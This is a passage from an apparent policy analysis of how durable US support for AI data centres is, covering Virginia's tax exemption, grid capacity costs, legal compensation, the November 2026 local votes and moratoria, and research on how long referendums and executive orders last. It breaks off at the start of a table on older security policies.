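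Five months later, the legislature's own auditors weakened the economic case for the exemption. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports their estimate that the exemption saved data centres an average of $811.5 million a year from 2021 to 2025, while the business it attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state tax. The auditors had put the return at about 48 cents per dollar in 2024. Most of the drop comes from one changed assumption, which Heckt explains in *JLARC*: the auditors used to attribute 90 to 100 percent of data-centre activity to the exemption and now attribute about half. Halving the old return would give 24 cents, close to the new estimate of 22.

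Even half may be too high an estimate of the share of activity that depended on the exemption. Tim Hamilton, an economist at the University of Richmond, told VPM News that he had seen estimates between 5 and 25 percent. At 25 percent, the return would fall to about 11 cents. None of these figures include local taxes, which are large in places such as Loudoun County, so the exemption looks worse for the state government than for Virginia as a whole.

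This is partial evidence of lock-in. The state had the legal power to end the exemption, and its Senate wanted to, but earlier promises gave the governor a reason to refuse. Nobody knows whether she and the House would adopt the same exemption today if Virginia had never had it. A legislative committee must make recommendations by 15 December 2026, and WVTF's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting on data center* (2026) found its members unsure what to propose in October. The case does show that such an exemption can be hard to remove even without a security label. Virginia adopted it to attract business, fourteen years before the first broad controls on AI chips, and the people who defended it in 2026 talked mainly about contracts and reputation.

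### Costs that begin with a forecast

Data centres can raise electricity bills before they are built. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, a region with more than 67 million people. It holds auctions up to three years ahead in which plant owners offer to have generating capacity available, and electricity customers ultimately pay for the capacity PJM buys. PJM decides how much to buy from a forecast of peak demand. If utilities expect new data centres, PJM buys more, which raises the price paid to every winning plant, including old ones.

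PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2027 produced about $16.4 billion in revenue. When PJM's market monitor modelled the auction without data centres, the total fell by about $6.5 billion, or 39.6 percent. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) attributes about $6.2 billion of that drop to data centres that were not yet operating. Forecast demand therefore accounted for about 95 percent of the modelled effect.

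Some of that demand may never appear. Developers often ask several utilities about the same project before choosing a site, so a forecast can count the project more than once. PJM now screens requests for duplicates and for projects unlikely to go ahead, but its customers will pay the price set in the auction even if some of the expected data centres never open. If a later government ended its support for the buildout, future forecasts might fall, but the government could not recover payments already made, including those to old power plants, which leave no new asset behind.

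The 39.6 percent figure is the monitor's estimate, not PJM's, and it compares two artificially restricted prices. A ceiling held down the actual price, and a floor limited how far the modelled price could fall. The monitor estimated that the auction would have cost about $26.3 billion without these restrictions. The model also keeps the supply of power mostly fixed, although more plants might have opened if builders had faced fewer delays. PJM attributes its capacity shortage to the surge in data centres and to problems in global supply chains. The estimate therefore measures how much the forecast demand mattered in a tight market, and the whole amount cannot be attributed to federal AI policy.

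The next auction had a similar result. According to Utility Dive, the monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, and it attributed $29.4 billion to them over the last four auctions.

Power lines carry the same risk for longer. If a utility builds a line for a campus that never opens, someone must still pay the unrecovered cost, known as a stranded cost. At Portsmouth, SB Energy has agreed to pay whether or not it uses the power. Without such a promise, the utility would usually ask regulators to let it charge other customers.

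### What technology companies have already promised

Companies have also made long commitments to one another. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to spend more than $3 trillion. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

At Portsmouth, the developer must finance buildings, transformers and power lines years before the computers bring in any revenue. OpenAI's leases commit it to paying rent, but a lender may doubt that it can pay for two decades, so Nvidia has taken on part of the risk. Nvidia's exposure could reach $105 billion, a maximum that depends on future events and not money it is spending now, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*.

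Revoking a federal order would not cancel any of these agreements. If the government withdrew a permit that a site needed, the companies would have to work out which of them bore the loss, and they would all have reason to ask the government to reverse the decision. But long contracts don't guarantee that a site will survive. A tenant can fail, and landlords often accept a payment to end a lease when the alternative is an empty building. Projects that have only been announced are easier to abandon. The developer STACK has said it would abandon a planned $73 billion campus in southern Virginia if the state repealed its exemption, which means it could still spend the money elsewhere.

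### What a government may have to pay

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, so a state that seized a data centre would owe roughly its market value. When a rule only makes property less valuable, courts since *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) have weighed the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and owners usually lose. Ending a tax break for future purchases, or refusing to permit a second campus, would probably not count as a taking.

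State law may protect an owner earlier. In Virginia, a landowner can gain a vested right to a zoning decision by relying on it in good faith and spending substantial sums. On 19 December 2023, King George County approved an agreement with Amazon for a campus of up to 17 data centres. A newly elected board rescinded it on 2 January. Amazon says it had immediately bought the land for almost $169 million and spent another $6 million on the project. The county later threatened to reverse part of the rezoning, and Amazon sued, according to GovTech's *Virginia Court Case Could Influence Other Data Center Fights*. All Virginia News' *Amazon changes course on water use for King George data center campus* (2026) reports that part of the dispute was still in court in October 2026 and that Amazon still planned to build. Even a reversal within two weeks can lead to years of litigation, although Amazon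 had spent most of the money on land it could sell.

A defective approval gives less protection. Residents in Prince William County, Virginia, stopped one of the country's largest planned data-centre complexes before construction began. In March 2026 a state appeals court cancelled the rezoning of about 1,760 acres for up to 37 data centres because the county had advertised its public hearing improperly. The court also kept in force an order barring construction, according to Potomac Local News' *Digital Gateway Projects Halted* (2026). Soisson's *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* (2026) reports that the developer QTS dropped its appeal in July, which ended its project.

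If a government has signed a contract, what it owes after a repeal depends largely on the contract's wording. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the federal government liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them. Congress could change the law, but the government had accepted the risk of a change and had to pay damages. Virginia's tax agreements, by contrast, state that the legislature may change the end date. A fifty-year lease without the Army's right to revoke it would leave the government in a much weaker position than the ordinary five-year lease.

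Foreign investors may also be able to seek compensation under investment treaties. Many of these treaties let a company take a government to international arbitration for seizing its investment or treating it unfairly. The Swedish power company Vattenfall brought such a claim after Germany decided to close its nuclear plants early. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, including about €1.4 billion for Vattenfall. German courts had separately ruled that the companies deserved compensation, so the treaty was only part of the pressure. An American company cannot use a treaty against its own government, but it may be able to use one to protect a data centre abroad.

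### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that sunk investment can give governments more freedom as well as constrain them. Before a mining company builds, it can choose among countries, so a government must offer low taxes and generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot take the mine away. The original bargain then becomes obsolete, because the government can raise taxes and the company will probably stay as long as it covers its running costs.

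Virginia's electricity tax fits this theory fairly well, because it falls on data centres already drawing power and the legislature imposed it after the companies had spent heavily. Josh Levi, who leads the industry group Data Center Coalition, complained that the state was trying to claw back its agreements, according to News From The States. But according to the same account, the idea of an energy tax came from industry lobbyists, who reportedly hoped to exchange it for a longer exemption. They got the tax but not the extension, which suggests the state had gained bargaining power, though not enough to end the exemption itself.

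The shortage of suitable sites further strengthens the state's position. The auditors told legislators that companies now care more about available power and local acceptance than about the exemption. Vivian Watts, a Democratic delegate, told the October meeting that other states were tightening their rules too, and said, "We have leverage we never had before." Companies' threats to leave are less convincing when it is also getting harder to build elsewhere.

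Data centres differ from mines because their owners must keep investing. At the invented campus, the host's bargaining power depends on when the chips were last replaced. Just after a replacement, the owner has $41.5 billion tied up there and will tolerate a higher tax. Just before the next one, it can spend its $30 billion elsewhere, and local officials have the most to lose. A government that wants to close a site should therefore act before new chips arrive, and one that wants more revenue should act afterwards. Each replacement gives the owner another chance to bargain. Compass used this kind of pressure when it threatened to withhold future investment rather than close its existing buildings.

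The same shift in bargaining power could work against the United States overseas. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that if American developers come to depend on foreign sites, the host countries could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and relocating would be too expensive to do quickly. It compares the danger, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. Washington might also end up promising to defend the countries that host the data centres.

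The host country could seize the buildings and the chips inside them, but its power would be limited. The chips would be out of date within a few years, Washington could refuse to license replacements, and the seizure would frighten other investors. The greater danger for the United States may be a short crisis in which a developer loses a large training site and cannot build another in time. Revoking an export licence would not help, because the chips would already be in the host country.

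## Has the buildout created more defenders or more opponents?

The AI buildout has created far more opponents than defenders, and the opponents won nearly every local vote on data centres in November 2026. But the defenders each have a lot to lose. Virginia's tax exemption survived 2026 because companies, the governor and one chamber of the legislature defended it. So far, defenders have been better at protecting what exists than at winning permission for more.

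### What the defenders would lose

Technology companies have the most money at stake, and some depend on a few states. All of OpenAI's planned sites are in states whose new governors backed a data-centre pause while campaigning, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data-centre projects.

Utilities profit from building power lines and plants, and data centres give them a reason to build more. If a large customer leaves early, the utility may have to absorb costs that regulators won't let it pass on. New contract terms reduce that risk. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) reports that Virginia will require 14-year commitments in contracts signed from January 2027, with collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt data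 centre. A utility with that protection would lose less from a change of policy, so it has less reason to oppose one.

Construction unions would lose future work, because a finished data centre needs few builders. But some proposed restrictions would help them. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, wants a moratorium until data centres meet conditions that include union labour. A union could accept a pause on those terms and expect better jobs when the pause ended. Federal agencies would lose tenants for their old industrial sites, but they answer to the president and can't campaign against a new policy the way a company can.

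Local governments may be the most dependent on data centres. In Loudoun County, Virginia, they bring in about $1.3 billion a year in tax revenue, or roughly $3,000 for each resident. Without it the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services, so even residents who dislike the buildings have a reason to keep them. Much of the money comes from a tax on computer equipment, which loses taxable value as it ages, so the county also needs owners to keep buying new chips. But the county can rely on its existing data centres and still refuse new ones. In March 2025 its supervisors ended the rule that let developers build data centres in some zones without the board's approval.

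Some owners of existing sites might gain from restrictions on new ones. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that existing facilities face less competition and may charge higher rents when new capacity is harder to build. Their owners would fight an order to close but have much less reason to fight a ban on new sites. The coalition is therefore weakest on whether to allow the next data centre, which is the question most governments are now deciding.

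### What the industry's money bought

Technology donors spent heavily on the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation of AI, is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

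NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the group spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. This is weak evidence of influence, because many of them were running in safe seats and had little record on AI. The group's best-known success was in a June primary, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Bores lost, even though Public First, a rival group that supports stricter regulation, had spent $15 million to help him.

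Public First spent more than $63 million in total, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Half of the donations to its super PAC came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. AI developers and their investors were therefore funding both sides of the dispute over AI regulation, and neither side was mainly concerned with where data centres should go.

Candidates who did talk about data centres often attacked them. Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and that Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. In Texas, Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans, who lost nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they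 couldn’t stop winning*. Musk had many reasons to want Republicans to win, so his spending does not measure the strength of the data-centre lobby.

The industry has done better when lobbying over a single measure. In Virginia, it helped save an exemption worth far more than all this campaign spending, but had to accept a new tax on electricity.

### What the polls asked

Between 2 and 18 March 2026, Gallup asked Americans for the first time whether they would favour or oppose the construction of a data centre in their area to support AI. Gallup (2026) found that 48 percent were strongly opposed, 23 percent somewhat opposed and 27 percent in favour. Opposition was 63 percent among Republicans and 75 percent among Democrats. In the same survey, only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

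Gallup offered no neutral answer, which probably raised the totals for both support and opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that a quarter of people neither supported nor opposed a local data centre, but opposition still rose from 49 percent in spring 2026 to 61 percent in summer. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked 3,200 adults a question much like Gallup's and found 65 percent opposed.

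Brookings' July 2026 commentary *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* treats data centres as a stand-in for wider public fears about AI and jobs. Those fears may explain why so many people disliked data centres to begin with, but they don't explain well why opposition has risen, because the Annenberg researchers found that people's expectations of AI and their views on regulating it had hardly changed since March.

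Household bills and local nuisance fit the timing better. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports that between January and August the share of adults who thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 percent, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30 to 49 percent. Opinion was evenly divided on local jobs and tax revenue, the two benefits that developers stress most.

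Pew found that people who lived near a data centre in August had much the same views of data centres as people who did not. The comparison covers only one point in time, and developers may have chosen places where residents were less likely to object, but it gives no sign that hosting a data centre makes people more supportive.

In a fall Pew survey, 58 percent of adults said they disliked political leaders who supported building data centres locally, and 9 percent said they liked them. Among Republicans, 49 percent disliked such leaders and 12 percent liked them.

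These polls mostly concern data centres built nearby. Someone can want the United States to have more computing power and still want the data centre in another county. The Gallup and University of Virginia questions mentioned AI but not national security, so they can't show how many people would accept a local data centre for the sake of the country's defence.

### Local and state pauses

Opponents have changed what gets built. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to a count cited by Brookings from Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy. The count combines cancelled projects with ones that may open only a few months late. Meanwhile, data-centre capacity under construction in the United States grew by 48 percent between December and June, according to The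 National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

Most local governments that act against data centres choose a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building them. In August 2026 the National League of Cities counted at least 76 local governments that had tried to restrict or ban new data centres, most of them successfully. Only three had passed permanent bans. The League's tracker is incomplete and predates the November votes. Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* reports that nearly 40 local governments in Georgia had approved some kind of pause. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that most states had at least one such city or county by early August, and that officials mostly wanted time to write standards.

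States moved more slowly. Legislators in at least 11 states had proposed moratoria by March 2026, but none had passed, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). In April, Maine's legislature passed one that would have stopped permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. By the autumn, at least 21 Maine municipalities had enacted similar limits of their own, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026).

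New York went further, though not as far as its legislature wanted. On 4 June both chambers passed a bill imposing a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres above 20 megawatts and setting rules on efficiency and electricity rates. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she instead issued Executive Order 62, which pauses only discretionary environmental permits for sites above 50 megawatts, according to Mondaq. A 30-megawatt site that the bill would have delayed can therefore proceed.

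Hochul's order was the first statewide moratorium, but New York had only six planned data centres in February, compared with 287 in Virginia, by Pew's count. Pausing an industry is easier where few companies want to build and few workers or councils expect to benefit.

Texas is a harder case because it has almost 23 percent of the country's planned capacity. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted the state as the centre of AI development, but the grid operator paused approvals for large new connections in August 2026, and the environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for data centres in September. Trump called Abbott's decision "a mistake", according to Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026).

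Abbott lost the election anyway. Two weeks later, the regulator resumed reviewing permits at his request. The timing suggests he had been responding to voters more than changing his mind. His Democratic successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January 2027 until the legislature passes protections for residents.

Other states set conditions for developers or left the decision to local officials. An executive order in Pennsylvania offers developers a smoother approval process if they comply with grid requirements. Florida passed a law that protects local governments' power to refuse large data centres, a power that a state legislature can otherwise take away.

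### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Supporters of limits won 40, according to the National Law Review. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain industrial projects. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, used a wider definition and tracked 47 referendums. The Associated Press reported that restrictions had passed in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete.

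Ohio had more measures than any other state. The table shows some of the unofficial results from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

| Place | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton | Ban data centres above 25 megawatts | 80% in favour |
| Piqua | Ban data centres above 25 megawatts | 67% in favour |
| Hubbard | Ban all data centres | 76% in favour |
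| Grove City | Require a citywide vote on very large developments | 54.6% in favour |
| Perry | Make developers post a bond before they receive tax incentives, and limit noise | 87% in favour |
| Wilmington | Reverse the rezoning of more than 500 acres (four votes) | At least 79% for reversal each time |
| Ashville | Uphold the village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX | 82% against |

Piqua's voters also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, a year after the commission approved a Meta data centre. Urbana's voters recalled their mayor as well. These recalls may affect more projects than the bans do, because council members elsewhere can now see that approving a data centre could get them recalled. Cleanview estimates that the November measures directly affected at least 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts of planned projects, counting only those with a reported size. That is a small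 share of the capacity planned nationwide.

The Week's *Data centers* reports the Washington Post's view that voters were demanding better terms rather than rejecting data centres. Perry's result fits that view, because its conditions on tax incentives won a larger share of the vote than any of Ohio's bans. But most of the Ohio measures were bans of some kind, and a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts keeps out nearly any site built to train large AI models. The Post's view seems more accurate for the governors' races than for these towns.

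Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans and won control of Congress. Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races the Associated Press had called supported stronger data center regulation or restrictions, and that 12 supported bans or moratoria. Cleanview counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. Those states account for 41 percent of the data center capacity that developers plan to build in the United States.

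Data centres were one issue among several. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The Associated Press found that the cost of living and government corruption mattered to many more people than data centres did. A different result might not have helped the industry much. In Ohio, the losing Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, had promised to halt new approvals on his first day in office. In Missouri, the Republican senator Josh Hawley backed a nationwide moratorium the day after the election (The Week, *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, 2026).

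The new governors will also meet resistance. Republicans still hold the Texas Senate and both chambers of Ohio's legislature, so permanent rules will require a deal with them. A governor can pause some permits by executive order, but the pause may last only as long as the order is in force.

### Did the security argument override local refusal?

Trump defended data centres as a national asset throughout the campaign, but local voters still restricted them. Since then, his appeal to them has relied on money as much as on security. Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions* quotes him as saying at his White House briefing on 20 November that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and then urging communities to bargain with developers: "Make them pay your community." This suggests he does not think the security argument is enough to persuade them.

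The administration would need legal authority to override a local ban. The Justice Department's opinion on displacing state law under the DPA might supply it, but there is no reported case of officials using the opinion to force a data centre on a county. Building on federal land is a quieter way around local refusal, and Anthropic recommended it in 2025 partly because it avoids state and local zoning. A charter amendment in Piqua doesn't affect the federal site at Portsmouth, on the other side of Ohio. Most planned data centres, though, are on private land.

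The administration has also declined to ask Congress for power over siting. In December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to draft a law that would displace state AI laws in conflict with federal policy, but told them to exclude state laws on data-centre infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms. Under such a law, a state might lose its rules on AI models but keep its moratorium on data centres. This exclusion makes it hard to argue that the security label defeats local control.

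Federal officials have concentrated on the complaint about electricity bills. Under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, large technology companies promised to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centres need. The pledge is voluntary, so a household whose bill rises has no claim against a company that breaks its promise. Since the election, a trade group called Infrastructure for America has announced a similar pledge on transparency and local investment, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

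The permitting bill that the Senate passed on 19 November would turn part of the pledge into law, but it was still pending in early December. September's bipartisan proposal paired a similar cost rule with protection for approved projects, so opponents would get relief on their bills and developers would get permits that are harder to revoke. Neither provision depends on a finding about national security.

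Local governments that have backed down have usually done so under pressure from state law and developers' lawyers. Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium, and a developer, RCM Hill, sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power. The commissioners withdrew the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and RCM Hill dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, Mondaq reports. Hood County, also in Texas, rejected a moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action, according to KBIA.

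Two other lawsuits rest on different arguments. In North Carolina, ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data centre because Chatham County had confirmed in a zoning permit that the use was allowed. It claims a vested right that the county's later moratorium can't remove. In California, a developer argues that Imperial County could pass an emergency moratorium only if it faced a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, which would require a data centre's opponents to prove an emergency.

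Such cases make hasty moratoria easy to attack but do not give developers a general right to build. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) notes that case law is still limited and that local powers vary by state. A county that holds a proper hearing, records its evidence and sets an end date for its moratorium should have a better chance of defending it than Hill County had.

### Does opposition stop the buildout or move it?

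One interpretation of events in 2026 is that lock-in has failed because of self-undermining feedback. Government help for data centres created opponents faster than supporters, and voters then removed officials who had approved the projects. The rival interpretation is that opponents have mainly changed where companies will build next, while existing sites keep operating and become more valuable.

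The forecasts support the second reading for the country as a whole. Rystad Energy expects developers to add 121 gigawatts between 2027 and 2030. A new pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5 percent, of that. If the pauses lasted another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, and most of the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030. Slow construction already delays far more capacity than the pauses would. Only 16 percent of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to be built still needs approval, because much of the rest is under way.

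These numbers depend on Rystad's judgement of which projects are real. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts for the same years, and Rystad has discounted more than half of that. Other analysts expected a larger effect. In CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research said Hinojosa's victory could stall 13 gigawatts in Texas alone. He was speaking before the Texas regulator resumed its reviews, when she would only have had to keep Abbott's pause in place.

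Some evidence suggests that new building is going where resistance is weaker. Most bans are in metropolitan areas, but two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). According to Pew, 39 percent of planned data centres are in counties that don't yet have one. Candidates for governor who supported moratoria lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, and developers could turn to those states. They could also build abroad, which would defeat the purpose of a policy meant to keep computing power at home.

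But developers may meet new opponents in the places they are moving to. In August 60 percent of rural adults told Pew that they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, the same share as in the country as a whole. Developers could also be refused locally in Florida, where state law protects the right to refuse. And the new rules on paying for the grid are spreading faster than the bans. Rystad says that requirements for long commitments and upfront security already apply in states with more than half of planned capacity, and that pending or promised rules would raise the share to about three-quarters. These costs will be much harder to avoid than a ban, which a company can escape by building in a neighbouring county.

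Support for new regulatory concessions is fragile, and in many towns it has collapsed, but existing data centres are in far less danger. The new governors' pledges concern new construction, so the 56.7 gigawatts that Cleanview counts as already under construction are less exposed, and WVXU expects permitted projects in Ohio to go ahead largely as planned. Existing sites may be safer because of lock-in, if officials have decided that closing one would cost too much to consider. Officials may also be content with the tax revenue. The governors who take office in January 2027 may provide better evidence, but only if one of them tries to close or shrink an operating site.

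Some opponents are now trying to make restrictions on data centres hard for later officials to reverse. Kansas voters approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Ohio, many towns put their limits into city charters, which a council cannot change as easily as an ordinary zoning rule. If a later council wanted a data centre for the revenue, it would have to persuade the voters first.

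The rules that protect households from grid costs may also make data centres harder to close once they are built. Before connecting, an operator must commit to many years of payments. An operator in Virginia that signs for 14 years in January 2027 will be committed until 2041. If a government wanted to close the site before then, both the operator and the utility would have a contract to defend.

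## How long have comparable policies lasted in the past?

It is too early to know how long the data-centre bans of 2026 will last, and the first broad controls on AI chips are only four years old. But researchers have followed hundreds of state measures for up to a century and thousands of presidential orders for decades, and counted how many survived. Few of those decisions concerned national defence, so the best evidence on security policy comes from older industries that the US government supported or restricted for security reasons.

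### Close referendums since 1900

We can learn little about lock-in by counting old laws still in force, because popular laws would probably have survived or passed later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff therefore studied more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage.

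Stanford IRISS's profile of Freitas-Groff's doctoral research, *Zach Freitas-Groff*, describes the method as a regression discontinuity design. A measure with 50.3 percent of the vote becomes law and one with 49.7 percent does not, although their support is almost equal and bad weather on polling day could have reversed either result. If a large group of measures that narrowly passed is later in force much more often than a similar group that narrowly failed, the original votes are the likely cause.

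A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. In the notation used earlier, *L*(100) is about 0.4. Some of the failed measures became law within a few years or decades, but after that the gap hardly closed. It was about as large for measures with big effects on state budgets as for minor ones. The gap was larger when policies that had become obsolete were left out.

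Current opinion cannot easily explain a gap of that size. The two groups of policies started with nearly equal support, so today's voters should like them about equally, unless living under a law changes people's minds. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that it does, or that policies build up their own supporters. So a few thousand votes cast long ago have left some states with laws their voters would no longer choose, or without laws their voters would now pass.

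His explanation is that people stop paying attention. A measure usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back to normal, and few people will spend time and money repealing the measure if it passed or trying again if it failed. A policy can therefore last without organised defenders like those that protected American pensions in Pierson's account.

Data centres don't fit this pattern well at present, because they were a major issue in the 2026 elections. Freitas-Groff found that measures were somewhat less likely to persist if they had more news coverage before the campaign or directly affected more people. This suggests that a tax exemption or rezoning that voters resent should be less durable than the average referendum measure. But few voters will ever hear of a new exclusion from environmental review, or of a lease that the Army has given up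 its right to revoke, so these are more likely to last for decades. Public interest in data centres could also fade, and the rules in force at that point, including the local bans, would have a good chance of staying.

The referendum results need some adjustment before being applied to data centres. The study covers close votes, but most of the Ohio bans passed easily. When Freitas-Groff simulated measures with more than 55 percent support, he found an effect about a quarter smaller after a century, because popular measures that fail often pass later. He also found that failed proposals in Congress often returned in a weaker form. Taxes showed a similar pattern, probably because legislators can bargain over a rate but not over a yes-or-no question. Virginia's legislature reached a similar compromise in 2026, when it kept its exemption but taxed data centres' electricity.

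### Executive orders from 1937 to 2021

Most executive orders survive a change of party, even though a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky examined roughly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that about 75 percent had never been revoked.

New presidents tend to choose a small number of executive orders to reverse. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, and Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, according to *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change existing orders. It also reports that later orders altered half of those issued between 1949 and 2013. Presidents revoked 31 percent of the orders from that period, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group. Very few amendments were drastic, and less than 1 percent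 essentially rewrote the original order.

Political scientists first tried to explain these reversals by partisan disagreement. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, a method for modelling how long things last before an event ends them. She found that how long an order lasted depended on its own features and on later changes in the political climate. Presidents were more likely to revoke orders issued by presidents they disagreed with. Lowande and Poznansky later corrected errors in the data, including 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president. They found that many of the estimates changed size or direction when they added or removed control variables, though the results on disagreement between presidents held up best.

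Lowande and Poznansky's own explanation is outcome immutability, the degree to which revoking an action cannot undo its results. They classed an order's results as hard to reverse if the order gave up assets the government could not recover, physically moved or altered property, or assigned property or staff to a specific purpose. About 41 percent of the orders met this test. Presidents later revoked 21 percent of those orders, compared with 30 percent of the others.

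One of their examples concerns surplus military equipment that the Pentagon lends to local police. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered the recall of tracked armoured vehicles and some other items. Donald Trump revoked the order two years later, but this changed almost nothing in practice, because by then the army had scrapped much of the equipment and some of the vehicles in Michigan had ended up as targets on a firing range.

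The American embassy in Israel is another example, and it comes close to the strict definition of lock-in. Trump moved the embassy from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem in 2018, and the government later sold the ambassador's old residence. As a candidate, Joe Biden said of the move, "I wouldn't reverse it. I wouldn't have done it in the first place." The sale made a return to Tel Aviv harder, but so did the diplomatic damage a return would probably cause.

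The 75 percent figure overstates how many orders still matter. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, nearly a quarter of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. Until then they would have counted as surviving. An order that transfers land has no further effect once the transfer is complete, so later presidents gain little by revoking it. Some of the 9-point difference therefore reflects orders that nobody needed to revoke.

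The classification is also broader than its name suggests. Lowande and Poznansky sorted 63 percent of the orders by searching their titles for set phrases, and they classed an order as hard to reverse if its title contained "imposing sanctions" or "blocking property". A president can lift sanctions and unfreeze a bank account, even if the business lost in the meantime never returns. They agreed on 177 of 200 orders that they classified separately by hand, so they applied their rules fairly consistently, but this agreement doesn't show that the categories are right.

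Trump's permitting order of July 2025 would probably count as easy to reverse under these rules. Lowande and Poznansky excluded orders that only set up a procedure. For example, they excluded a 1992 order on how to privatise public infrastructure because it did not sell any particular road or bridge. The permitting order similarly directs agencies to offer land but does not lease any particular site. Looking only at the order could therefore understate the risk of lock-in, because a 50-year lease signed as a result could bind the government until the 2070s.

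Two of the study's control variables come close to isolating security policy, although the study was not designed to do so. Orders issued during wars had about 38 percent lower odds of revocation in the next presidential term than orders issued in peacetime, other things equal. For an order with the average 11 percent chance of revocation, that would mean a fall to about 7 percent. Orders on foreign policy showed no clear difference from orders on other subjects. An actual war may therefore protect a policy in a way that a connection with foreign affairs does not, but this reading is tentative because some wars continued into the next term, when the new president still had the same use for the orders.

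### Four older security policies

The histories of nuclear power, wool, synthetic fuel and encryption are useful for seeing how a security argument holds up once circumstances change, which rates taken from all kinds of policy cannot show. In each case the government gave a security reason, and enough time has passed to compare the original plan with what happened.

| Policy | Began | First planned end | What happened |
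|---|---|---|---|
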